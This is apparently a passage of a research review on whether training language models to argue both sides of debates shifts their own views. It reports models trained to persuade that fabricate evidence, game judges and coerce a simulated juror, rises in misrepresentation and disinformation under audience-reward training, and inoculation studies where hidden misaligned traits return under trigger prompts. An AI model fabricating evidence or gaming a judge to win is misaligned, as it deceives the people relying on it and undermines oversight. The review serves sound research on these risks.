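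A further experiment suggests that failure to recognise false evidence isn't the main cause of the fabrication. Wei and colleagues trained the models to tell real evidence from false, alongside the training in persuasion. The models became nearly perfect at spotting fabrications, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. When the researchers instead subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy, the number fell by more than half, but the models did not get significantly better at spotting fabrications. Recognising a false claim and refraining from making one seem to be separate skills. The measure is crude, however, because a model would count as using one misaligned strategy whether it fabricated evidence six times in a game or three.

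### Winning customers, voters and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) also rewarded models only for winning over an audience, but found much smaller changes. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. They prompted the models to stay faithful to the source.

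The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or article. Twenty simulated audience members, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between the two, and the model trained on the majority's choice. El and Zou call this rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience members thought of the messages. Both messages promoted the same thing, so nobody had a reason to point out false claims.

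In head-to-head comparisons, the trained models beat the originals between 50% and 58% of the time. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 choices (56%). GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems. These are the shares of messages it flagged before training and after training with text feedback.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
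| Populist language in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Figures not in the source, campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Figures not in the source, social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts, social media posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The figure rose in nine of the ten pairs. El and Zou report the changes as relative increases, which makes small changes look large. The largest, a 189% rise in "disinformation" for Qwen, means about 49 of 1,024 posts contained a figure that wasn't in the article, up from 17. In one of these posts, a death toll of "at least 78" became 80. For sales pitches, the increases amount to only a few texts per thousand.

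The abstract also pairs mismatched results from different training methods and models. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, but the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from text feedback. For elections, the abstract combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average, but election disinformation didn't change overall and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

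A short search found no published critique of El and Zou's experiment, but a related result has been challenged. An earlier paper claimed that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead people. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a post on the forum LessWrong, re-examined that paper and argues that major bugs in the code may explain a significant part of its findings. Results of this kind need independent replication, especially El and Zou's, which are modest.

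The election task comes closest to training a model to argue both sides. The candidates presumably belonged to both main parties, so the model would have campaigned for people who disagreed with each other, yet its populist language still increased. A phrase such as "fight for the people" suits almost any candidate, so a model can learn it while campaigning for either party. El and Zou didn't break the results down by party or ask the models which candidates they preferred.

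### What arguing for the defence might undo

Nobody has tested what would happen if Wei and colleagues' model were trained to defend the accused in half of the games. The predictions below are inferences from the distinction between opposed effects, which cancel, and shared effects, which add up.

| Possible effect of prosecution training | After equal practice for the defence |
|---|---|
| A lean towards conviction (not measured) | May cancel |
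| Inventing evidence | Adds up, since a false alibi helps the defence as a false confession helps the prosecution |
| Telling the juror what probability to hold | Adds up |
| Misstating the burden of proof | The prosecution's and defence's errors about the law may cancel, but the habit of misstating it adds up |
| Accepting fabricated claims as true | Depends on why the model accepts them |

The lean towards conviction is the least certain entry, because even one-sided training may not produce it. The model would drift that way only if winning speeches made it more willing to convict, when asked neutrally, than losing speeches did. This is plausible here, since the winning speeches claimed more certainty and more evidence.

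Invented numbers can illustrate the last row. Suppose a model initially accepts 20% of false claims, whichever side they help. Prosecution training raises this to 35% for false claims that point to guilt and 25% for those that point to innocence. If defence training has the opposite effect, and the increases from the two kinds of training add together, the model then accepts 40% of both kinds. It no longer favours the prosecution, but it is much worse at spotting false claims than it was at the start.

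If prosecution training had instead raised the first figure to 35% and lowered the second to 5%, defence training would bring both back to 20%. Wei and colleagues' test can't distinguish these cases because all its false claims came from the prosecution. Adding false claims that help the defence would fix this, and adding genuine evidence would show whether the model had simply become more likely to say "true".

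Equal practice on both sides might also give a model unequal incentives to fabricate. If a juror starts out 10% sure of guilt, a prosecutor can gain up to 90 points, while a defence lawyer in a separate session can gain at most 10. Since the models fabricated more when facing the stubborn juror than the neutral one, the defence might have little reason to invent anything, and the model would learn to fabricate mainly for the prosecution. A debate would reduce this imbalance, because the defence would also have to undo the prosecution's gains.

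### An opponent who can object

The strongest reason to doubt these predictions is that Wei and colleagues' juror heard only one side. An opponent with the same list of evidence could have pointed out that it contained no confession or surveillance video. If the juror marked down whichever side was caught inventing evidence, the model would learn honesty from both roles. The debate runs described earlier give this some support, since adding an opponent reduced judge hacking in one and coincided with more quotation in another.

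Successful objections might have roughly the same effect as the penalty in the experiment that subtracted reward for misaligned strategies. The penalty mainly reduced coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what to believe. Fabrication and distortion were harder to remove. The models also gained much less persuasive power with the penalty than without it, so a trainer who cares only about winning would have a reason to leave it out.

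In self-play, the model is its own opponent, and one-sided training made it worse at recognising fabrications. Debate might prevent this by rewarding the model for catching them. The extra training in spotting false evidence suggests that a model can quickly learn to do this, at least when the trainer supplies the right answers.

As in the debates about science-fiction stories, objecting to fabrications doesn't discourage them if the juror can't check the evidence. The juror needs to see the list or have a program check each exhibit against it.

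## Fine-tuning experiments: does training on stances carry over to neutral questions?

Wei and colleagues never asked their trained prosecutor models whether they thought a defendant was guilty. In several fine-tuning experiments, researchers did ask models for their views, before and after training them on texts that lean one way. Nearly all of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate supplied texts, so they had no judge, opponent or reward. They can still show whether training on opposing texts moves a model's own view in opposite directions by equal amounts, as the cancellation argument requires.

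### Economics answers that moved opinions about crime

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) prepared left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced sets of answers to the same 200 economics questions. The answers were dry academic prose that a content filter would not stop. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set, then asked it about subjects missing from the training data, such as criminal justice, medicine and the environment. A language model scored the political lean of each response, with higher scores meaning further left. The shift is each fine-tuned model's average score minus the original model's.

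Across the unrelated topics, the left-leaning data moved the model by +0.17 and the right-leaning data by −0.19. Answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. If the two effects added up, a model trained on both sets would shift by −0.02, about a tenth of either shift. This is good evidence that the carry-over from each side can be nearly equal and opposite, but how closely the two shifts match depends on the model and the test.

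| Test | Left-leaning data | Right-leaning data | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, academic economics answers | +0.17 | −0.19 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4.1, practical business and finance answers | +0.13 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-3 12B, economics answers | +0.09 | −0.04 | +0.05 |
| OpinionsQA (questions from American opinion polls) | +0.02 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

In Gemma, a smaller open model, more than half of the leftward shift would remain after the addition. The right-leaning data moved the model about twice as far as the left-leaning data on the poll questions, which need no judge and use a different scale. However, the numbers are so small that rounding makes this ratio unreliable.

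Mixing in other data can also make the left and right shifts unequal. When Graham and colleagues combined each economics set with an equal amount of ordinary helpful-assistant data, the left-trained model kept about half of its shift and still leaned measurably left in all ten political categories, while the right-trained model had a clear shift in only two. A developer would probably mix debate training with other data, so opposing shifts that were equal without that data might no longer be equal.

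The model trained on balanced answers ended up to the right of the original. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's usual answers. The shift could also be due to flattening, where learning to give balanced answers moves a model towards the middle. Language models typically lean left, so this would move them right. To separate the two explanations, somebody could train a model that starts out on the right on the same answers. It would move further right if the economics leans right, and left if the cause is flattening.

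The researchers also tested how extreme the models' answers were, using 85 prompts designed to draw out hard-right views and 85 to draw out hard-left views. A judge scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1.

| Model | Hard-right prompts | Hard-left prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Trained on right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Trained on left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |

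Both kinds of training raised both scores, so balanced practice wouldn't cancel the increase. A model trained on both sets could have an average lean near zero and still give more extreme answers than before. However, many of the prompts push the model towards extreme content, so the scores may have risen partly because the model became less resistant to leading questions.

These experiments don't test the prompts used in debate training. The economics questions didn't include an instruction to argue for the left or the right, so the prompt gave no reason for the political lean of the answers.

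### Sports teams that moved politics the same way

Data sets that look like opposites don't always have opposite effects. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to name a favourite sports team. One copy learned from 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states, and the other from 99 examples naming teams from the American South. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative. Each model then answered nine political questions, such as how much it supported gay marriage, giving a number from 0 to 9 for each.

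Both trained models moved away from the original in similar ways. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and also supported abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 with near certainty, while both trained models occasionally answered 1. They also often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, while the original gave 5.

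In the terms of the earlier equations, the shared part of the effect was large and the opposed part was small, so training one model on both lists of teams would probably add the two changes together. This doesn't refute the cancellation argument, because a list of Southern teams may not affect the model the way conservative text does. But a trainer can't assume that two sets of texts will push a model in opposite directions just because people would classify them as opposites.

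Terry offers two explanations for the similarity. The original model tended to say that, as an AI, it had no opinions, so the fine-tuned models may have learned to state them. Or they may have become less coherent. When Terry asked the coastal model to explain a rating of 9 for abortion, one reply was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". On a scale like this one, incoherence can look like a change of view. If a model had always answered 9, random answers would pull its average down towards the middle, which would look like flattening.

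Other evidence supports the first explanation. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) fine-tuned the smaller Qwen2.5-7B on harmless persuasive texts, then raised topics without asking it to persuade anyone. The model's score for attempted persuasion rose from 59% to 72% on ordinary matters of opinion and from 23% to 59% on conspiracy theories. It often took a definite stance, sometimes for the claim and sometimes against it. Debate training could likewise make a model more willing to take sides without making it favour either one.

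### Equal statements for both sides

In debate training, the prompt does tell the model which side to argue. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Speak For Diverse People?*, trained small models this way on equal numbers of statements for each side. Their method, DEBATUNE, was meant to help a model write for whichever side a user asks for. It starts from 710 controversial topics, of which 630 were for training and 80 for testing:

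1. For each side of a topic, ChatGPT writes several one-sentence arguments. The standard version of the method uses three.
2. Two copies of ChatGPT debate each argument for two rounds, one defending it and the other attacking it.
3. The defender writes a final statement with the whole debate in view.
4. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model learns to produce that statement when the prompt gives the topic, the side and the argument.

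GPT-4, which was not told the assigned side, judged whether each of the trained model's statements supported a single position throughout. The table shows the share that supported the assigned side throughout.

| Training data | Told to support the proposition | Told to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot conversations (Vicuna) | 90.0% | 79.6% |
| Equal statements for both sides, without debate | 94.6% | 81.3% |
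| Equal statements for both sides, after two rounds of debate | 95.8% | 97.9% |

Vicuna, the comparison model, was worse at opposing propositions than at supporting them. For example, when asked to argue against mandatory organ donation, it argued in favor. The gap was slightly wider (13 points instead of 10) for a model trained on equal numbers of supporting and opposing statements written without debate. It disappeared only when the training statements came from debates. So training on equally many statements for each side doesn't guarantee that a model will argue both equally well, because the content of the statements also matters.

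The stance tests all named a side, so they don't show what the model would say about organ donation without being given one. The closest to a neutral test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When Li and colleagues trained Vicuna further on the debate statements, its score rose from 50.3 to 50.9, and another model's rose from 48.0 to 49.9. These scores give no sign that practising both sides made the models less accurate, but the questions weren't about the topics used in training. It would be easy to ask the models about those same 710 topics without naming a side.

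### Instructions that hold a trait back

Research on inoculation prompting gives a reason to expect that naming the side in the training prompt would limit carry-over. In this technique, a developer with useful training data that contains an unwanted trait adds an instruction to the training prompts asking for the trait, then leaves the instruction out when using the model. The model shows much less of the trait than if it had been trained on the same data without the instruction.

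In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment that closely resembles both-sides training, using languages instead of opinions. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French, then gave it unrelated prompts.

| Instruction during training | Language afterwards, with no instruction |
|---|---|
| None | About 60% Spanish, 40% French |
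| "You always speak in Spanish", on the Spanish half only | French |
| The matching instruction for French, on the French half only | Spanish |

The first row fits the earlier prediction that unlabelled text pulls a model towards the mixture in the data. The other two rows show that if a trainer instructs the model to argue against uniforms but gives no instruction in the examples that argue for them, the model may learn only the case for uniforms, even though the data is perfectly balanced. Assigned-side debate labels both sides, an arrangement the table doesn't include. Both labels would presumably hold the traits back, and the model would stay close to where it started.

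Tan and colleagues suggest that the technique works by making the training text less surprising. A model given the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" is already likely to produce Spanish, so training does little to change its general behaviour. Instructions that didn't describe the trait had no such effect. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brought out a behaviour before training, the better it usually worked. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases where they could calculate one.

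A prompt to argue for uniforms should therefore work well, since it describes the text's stance exactly. But it might work less well for the side a model disfavours. A model that strongly favours uniforms may write a weak case against them, even when prompted. It would then be worse at predicting a forceful case by another author, so training on that case would change it more. This would be another way flattening could happen. It should matter less in self-play, where the model trains on its own texts, which it is likely to predict well.

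The side label also leaves out much of what a debater learns. In another experiment by Tan and colleagues, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model afterwards answered in English but still often used capitals. "Argue for uniforms" describes a stance but doesn't mention exaggeration or invented quotations, so training with that label could keep the stance from carrying over to neutral questions without stopping the bad habits. Wichers and colleagues showed that instructions can target habits too. They trained a model on persuasive but abusive replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Most of the training instructions that asked for a mean or harassing reply made the model less abusive once the instruction was removed.

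Both teams tested only supervised fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues also found that small changes in wording could matter a great deal, and their preliminary experiments suggest that the protection may weaken as training continues. The possible weakening is more worrying here than the sensitivity to wording, because debate training by reinforcement learning can be long.

### How the trait comes back

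Later experiments have found that an instruction during training often hides a trait without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) studied models whose training data led them to identify as Hitler. When the training included one inoculating instruction, none of the models did so once the instruction was absent. When the researchers put it back, the models did so 90% of the time, and close paraphrases had a similar effect. The inoculated models' rate of general misalignment was also low with no instruction, at 2% of answers compared with 11% for models trained without inoculation, but it rose to 13% under some other prompts.

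Debate training is meant to make a model argue for uniforms when told to, but it becomes a problem if the model also takes that side when the prompt doesn't assign one. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found that even a negated version of the training instruction often brought the trained behaviour back, though the strength of the effect varied widely between training runs. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers an explanation. Prompts restored more of the behaviour when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one produced by the training instruction, and this similarity predicted the effect better than the wording alone.

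*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) measured the leakage under six kinds of prompt that don't ask for the trait, including no system prompt. In three experiments on harmful advice, a modified version of the method leaked most under prompts with the same structure as the training instruction. The modified version leaked less than the ordinary one in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33.

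A neutral question about uniforms is a hard test by this standard. It shares its topic, and perhaps most of its wording, with the two debate prompts, so it may trigger more of the trained behavior than an ordinary conversation would. But it resembles both prompts about equally, so training on the two sides could push the answer in opposite directions by similar amounts and cancel out. Nobody seems to have measured this, and the result may depend on phrasing, since "Why should schools require uniforms?" is closer to the pro-uniform prompt.

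### First-person reactions and the beliefs behind them

A prompt that gives the model a role without naming the view it will express seems to offer much less protection. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten open models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. They trained each version of a model on reactions that expressed one of six beliefs about the self: that one is worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the positive opposite of one of these. Every prompt told the model it was an ordinary person talking with a counsellor, and almost none of the reactions named the belief.

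The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians that offered six possible replies to each situation, one for each belief. They looked at kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how the model would cope or why it thought something had happened. Before training, the models chose the reply for the relevant belief 16.7% of the time, which is chance. After training, they chose it 31% to 41% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers removed the counsellor prompt or replaced it with a standard assistant prompt, the shift was 44% to 88% as large.

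This fits the research on inoculation, because "you are talking with a counsellor" does not imply that the reaction will be one of worthlessness. A prompt that assigns a side in a debate indicates more about the response, so it should limit the spread better. Presenting the reactions as somebody else's reduced the spread only slightly. Here are the shifts for Llama-3.1-8B when the same sentences appeared in four forms.

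| Form of the training sentences | Shift towards the belief |
|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points |
| Another person's thoughts | 16.5 points |
| Entries in the model's own thought record | 13.8 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points |

Stances spread furthest when they were written as the model's own replies, which is the form a debate speech takes. The effect was still half as large with the worksheet, so telling a model that a text is only an exercise may not stop it from learning the view behind it.

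Wu and colleagues trained on opposite beliefs separately, so they didn't test whether "capable" and "incapable" cancel out. They did find that mixing in reactions from different negative beliefs blurred the target belief more than mixing in neutral reactions, so competing beliefs can weaken each other. But training on one belief also raised its opposite relative to other beliefs with the same tone as that opposite. A model trained on "incapable" became more likely to talk about competence in general. If debates about uniforms have the same effect, training a model to argue both sides might leave its preference unchanged but make it bring up uniforms more often.

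Training on neutral reactions raised the choice of "worthy" by 14 to 24 points in the three models where the researchers tried it. Like the balanced economics answers, this shows that text which takes no side can still change a model's answers. An experiment on both-sides training needs a comparison model trained on the same amount of unrelated text. Without one, researchers may attribute to the debates a change that any fine-tuning would have caused.

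The trained beliefs also changed behaviour. On factual questions that both versions answered correctly when forced to choose, the "incapable" version chose "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as the "capable" one when it had that option. Debaters on both sides write confidently. If that tone makes a model more confident in general, practising both sides equally would reinforce the effect, and the model might choose "I don't know" less often. This is speculation, but anyone with a debate-trained model could test it with the same questions.

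### Even-handed answers with a partisan structure underneath

All these experiments judge a model by its answers, which can be even-handed for more than one reason. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Meta trained the base version only to predict text, and trained the Instruct version further to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

In earlier work, Tam used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in the Instruct model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text. A text's partisan score is its position along this direction. For the new study, she gave the base and Instruct models 84 unfinished sentences. The base model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", while the Instruct model described the policy neutrally. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 and the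 Instruct model's from −0.01 to 0.39, a range less than a quarter as wide.

Tam then looked for smaller components of the activity with recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. She found five, which were sometimes active in the base model but never in the Instruct model on these 84 prompts. When she artificially increased the component for attacks on Biden, the base model called government diversity programmes "a joke", but the Instruct model still described them in balanced terms.

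Tam concludes that the further training left the partisan structure in place and cut its connection to the text. "Cut" is probably too strong, because some connection remains: in her earlier work, pushing the Instruct model along the whole partisan direction changed its stances. The comparison of scores is also rough, as Tam acknowledges, because she found the direction in the Instruct model and it may not measure partisanship in the base model. The result also comes from one small model from 2024, which was trained directly to be balanced rather than to argue both sides.

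Even so, the study affects how to interpret a flattened answer. A model that used to favour uniforms and now writes balanced essays about them may have lost its preference or may just have stopped expressing it. Tam suggests that other researchers have found left-leaning answers in models whose essays look balanced because a test that demands "agree" or "disagree" rules out a balanced reply. Her study didn't include such a test, but a researcher could give a debate-trained model both an essay question and a forced choice. If its essays are balanced but it still picks uniforms nine times out of ten when it has to choose, the training has changed how it writes but not its preference.

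An unchanged answer could mean that the effects of arguing each side cancelled out or that the training didn't carry over. It could also mean that the model's habit of writing balanced essays hid a change, since that habit may persist whatever the model learns from the debates. The comparison with one-sided training described earlier would help here too. If even one-sided training doesn't change the essays, they may not be a sensitive enough measure, and the researcher would need to use forced choices or compare the model's internal activity before and after training.

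An unexpressed preference isn't part of a model's own view as defined here, but it could still affect how stable the model's answers are. Although GPT-4.1's developer had already trained it in acceptable behaviour, fine-tuning it on 200 economics answers changed its answers on crime and the environment. To see whether debate training leaves a similar weakness, a researcher could fine-tune the original model and the debate-trained model on the same few one-sided texts and compare how much each model's answers change.

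## People and untrained models after arguing or hearing a side

People often change their opinions after arguing for a side they were assigned, and a language model may answer a question differently if its conversation already contains arguments about it. Neither case changes a model's weights, so both are only indirect evidence about debate training. They can still help show whether opposite arguments have equal and opposite effects, as the cancellation argument requires.

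### People who argue for a side they didn't choose

In 1954, the psychologists Janis and King reported that people who improvised a speech for a view they disagreed with shifted their private opinions towards it. They shifted more than people who only heard the speech or who read out a prepared one while concentrating on their delivery, so making up the arguments seemed to matter.

Later work showed that people can shift before they have argued. Greenwald (1969), in *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, told 50 students that they would write essays supporting an assigned side, either general or specialised college education. The students first judged ten statements, five for each side, and then gave their opinions, but they never wrote the essays.

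Their opinions still leaned towards the side they expected to defend. Among students who initially favoured general education, those assigned to argue for specialised education ended up 3.3 points closer to it on a 20-point scale than those assigned their own side. Among students who initially favoured specialised education, the assignment made only a 1.0-point difference. The groups were small, and the gap between 3.3 and 1.0 could be due to chance.

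The students' judgments of the statements may explain the shift. Those who expected to defend their own view accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, as people usually do. Those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about the same number of arguments from each side, so the assignment removed a bias without creating the opposite one. If this explanation is right, preparing both cases would make a person's view more moderate, because preparing the opposing case would weaken it and preparing their own case would leave it roughly unchanged.

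### An hour of debate didn't reverse the shift

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from student debating competitions, where the organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters at four competitions, in Munich, Rotterdam, Amsterdam and London (the last two online). The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and argued about 19 motions, such as whether to regret the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. They had 15 minutes to prepare, and filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after it, before they heard who had won.

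Schwardmann and colleagues asked debaters how likely a factual statement was to be true, where its truth would favor one side of the motion. They also asked how likely the proposing side was to win most of the other debates on the motion. More accurate answers to both questions gave debaters a better chance of a cash prize. Debaters also divided money between a neutral charity and one connected to the motion. The table shows the average gap between the two sides in the direction of their assigned positions.

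| Measure | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in convenient facts | 7 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| Confidence in the side's case | 6 percentage points | 8 percentage points |
| Donation, in nine steps | Close to zero | About a quarter of a step |

The first two gaps before the debate are about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that their effects are about 21% of the average effect in laboratory studies. Raising the prize for accuracy from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect. More experienced debaters shifted less in their factual beliefs but no less in their confidence.

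The debate didn't bring the two assigned sides back together, even though debaters counted more arguments for the other side afterwards than before. The gap between left-leaning and right-leaning debaters, which nobody had been assigned to defend, did narrow, apparently because they had heard both sides.

The study also offers a rough test of whether arguing either side shifts beliefs by the same amount. At the online tournaments, the adjudicators, who had no side to defend, answered the same factual questions as the debaters. On a scale where higher numbers favour the proposition, the adjudicators averaged 54.6, while the two groups of debaters averaged 51.5 and 60.5. Schwardmann and colleagues conclude that both sides persuaded themselves equally. Taken at face value, however, the debaters' averages differ from the adjudicators' by 3.1 points in one direction and 5.9 in the other, which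 would leave a net shift of 2.8 points towards the proposition. This could be noise or a difference between adjudicators and debaters that is unrelated to arguing.

Debaters changed sides between motions, but nobody argued both for and against the same motion. Doing so would be the closest human equivalent of self-play. An experimenter could have people argue both sides of one motion in a random order and survey their views before, between and after the two arguments. The random order matters because the side argued last might have the larger effect.

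### Copies that hear both sides

Rennard and colleagues came closer to testing equal exposure in models, because the copy whose view they measured heard both sides and argued for neither. It rated its agreement with a statement from −10 to 10, read a four-speech debate between two other copies, and rated its agreement again. The statements came mainly from the Political Compass, a widely used political quiz.

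Rewording the question also shifts ratings, so a shift after a debate is weak evidence of a changed view unless it is larger than the shift from rewording. Here are the average shifts after a debate, with the shifts from rewording in brackets.

| Topic | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 2.49 (1.09) | 3.45 (0.28) | 0.28 (0.41) |
| Economics | 1.69 (0.58) | 1.88 (1.82) | 0.12 (0.13) |
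| Society | 2.81 (1.24) | 3.99 (0.84) | 0.31 (1.87) |
| Secularity | 0.55 (0.05) | 3.20 (0.60) | 4.52 (4.41) |
| Morality | 2.44 (2.28) | 3.28 (1.27) | 0.81 (2.12) |
| Sexuality | 0.14 (0.65) | 1.45 (0.09) | 0.06 (0.07) |

Debates with equal exposure to both sides moved Qwen2's views no further than rewording did. Llama's views moved much further on every topic except economics. GPT-4's views stayed the same on sexuality and roughly the same on morality, but shifted on the other four topics. The smallest Llama model's views shifted by 6 to 10 points depending on the topic, or up to half the scale.

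Rennard and colleagues conclude that models' views change least on sexuality and morality. The figures for these three models support the conclusion about sexuality, but all three shifted more on morality than on economics.

These averages measure the size of a shift but not its direction, so they can't distinguish flattening from drift towards one side. Rennard and colleagues report that balanced debates often strengthened the view a model already had. In one example, a model rated a same-sex couple's right to adopt at 8 before the debate and 10 afterwards. The exposure also wasn't perfectly equal, because the speaker who disagreed with the statement always went first and the one who agreed always spoke last. The researchers also reminded the listening copy of its first rating, which may have made it less likely to change that rating.

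In another version, the researchers told the speaker defending the model's original opinion to argue badly. Mistral Large's average shift on moral questions rose from 1.30 to 7.57 points, while Llama 70B's stayed about the same (3.28 and 3.10). For some models, then, a difference in quality between the two cases matters far more than giving each side two speeches. A model that argues one side worse than the other would create such a difference without being told to.

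Twenty people also read debates that GPT-4 wrote on 16 statements. Their ratings changed most on nonsense claims (such as red cars being faster than yellow ones) and on misinformation. On abortion, none changed their rating by even one point.

### Arguing for one side while hearing the other

In the debates in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each measured model argued for its starting view against a model from a different family that held the opposite view. The topics were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. If arguing for a view strengthened it as much as hearing the other side weakened it, ten rounds of debate should have changed the measured model's view little.

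Geng and colleagues measured stated beliefs by having the model choose between two statements. They measured behaviour separately, by asking what the model would do or giving it tools to choose from, and had another model judge which side the action implied. They also ran one-sided sessions, in which only the other model in the conversation tried to persuade, using one of five techniques such as facts or appeals to empathy.

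| Model | Stated belief changed, debate | Stated belief changed, one-sided persuasion | Behaviour changed, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 60.8% to 72.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 15.1% to 29.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 22.8% to 24.4% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% to 42.2% | 23.9% |

GPT-5 abandoned more than half of its choices while it was supposed to defend them. Arguing back may have protected it a little, since it changed its choices even more often when it was only a target and did not argue back. Arguing back did not clearly protect the other three models. These rates of change are probably higher than they would be for ordinary questions, because the researchers picked cases on which models already disagreed.

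Claude Sonnet 4 changed its behaviour more often than its stated beliefs, and GPT-5 did the reverse. In one-sided sessions with these two models, most changes in stated belief came in the early rounds, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on. Testing only a debate-trained model's opinions could therefore miss a change in its behaviour.

Geng and colleagues also had models read political books. The models' stated beliefs moved towards the politics of the book, and conservative books had the larger effect. The researchers think this is because the models started out mostly progressive and had more room to move to the right. If so, reading equally from both sides would pull such a model towards the middle.

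### Supporting and refuting arguments

In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) gave four models each of the 62 Political Compass statements alone, with one argument for it, and with one argument against it. GPT-4 had written the arguments. The models answered each version ten times on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The shifts below are calculated from her averages for prompts that contained the argument and the question together.

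| Model | No argument | Shift with a supporting argument | Shift with a refuting argument | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R | −0.38 | +0.77 | −0.66 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +0.39 | −0.04 | −0.92 | −0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 | −0.31 | +0.88 | +0.38 | +1.26 |
| Mistral | −0.28 | +1.07 | −0.30 | +0.77 |

The last column would be zero if the effects of arguments for and against a statement cancelled out, and only Command R comes close to that. On average, Llama 3.2 moved towards agreement even when the argument was against the statement.

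In every row, the sum has the opposite sign to the model's starting answer. We'd expect this if a model has more room to move away from its starting answer than further in the same direction, as Geng and colleagues proposed for political books. But there are only four models, and none saw both arguments at once, so we are assuming that the shifts can be added. DeepSeek's row may also contain an error, because its averages are identical in Kaur's two experimental set-ups even though the sizes of its shifts differ.

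In the second set-up, the model answered first and then received the argument as a follow-up. Refuting arguments now moved all four models further than supporting ones, counting movement in either direction. Mistral moved by an average of 1.43 after refuting arguments and 0.96 after supporting ones. But its average answer fell by only 0.24 after refuting arguments, so it must have moved towards agreement on many statements. Kaur describes the models as sycophantic, meaning that they adapt their stance to whatever argument they are given. That fits the general pattern, but not the moves towards agreement after refuting arguments.

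### Which of these effects could training reproduce?

Like the shifts in the group discussions of opinion questions described earlier, these shifts end with the conversation, unless the model has a memory feature that reloads the text. Geng and colleagues measured their models immediately afterwards and did not determine how long the changes last.

Persuasion within a debate could still affect what the model learns. A debater that concedes halfway through will usually lose, whichever side it is on, so training should discourage conceding. That might make the model harder to persuade in general. Arguing both sides equally wouldn't cancel this habit, or any other that helps both sides. Nobody seems to have tested for this effect.

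Some explanations for why people shift toward the side they argue apply to models better than others. Greenwald lists several, including that people search for arguments on their assigned side, remember those arguments better, and trust arguments they came up with themselves. Schwardmann and colleagues found that debaters' extra work on their own side's arguments accounts for part of the shift. In self-play the model writes for both sides, so the extra work on one side should largely even out over a whole run. Trust in one's own arguments may have a counterpart in models, since Wu and colleagues found that stances spread furthest when the training text took the form of the model's own replies.

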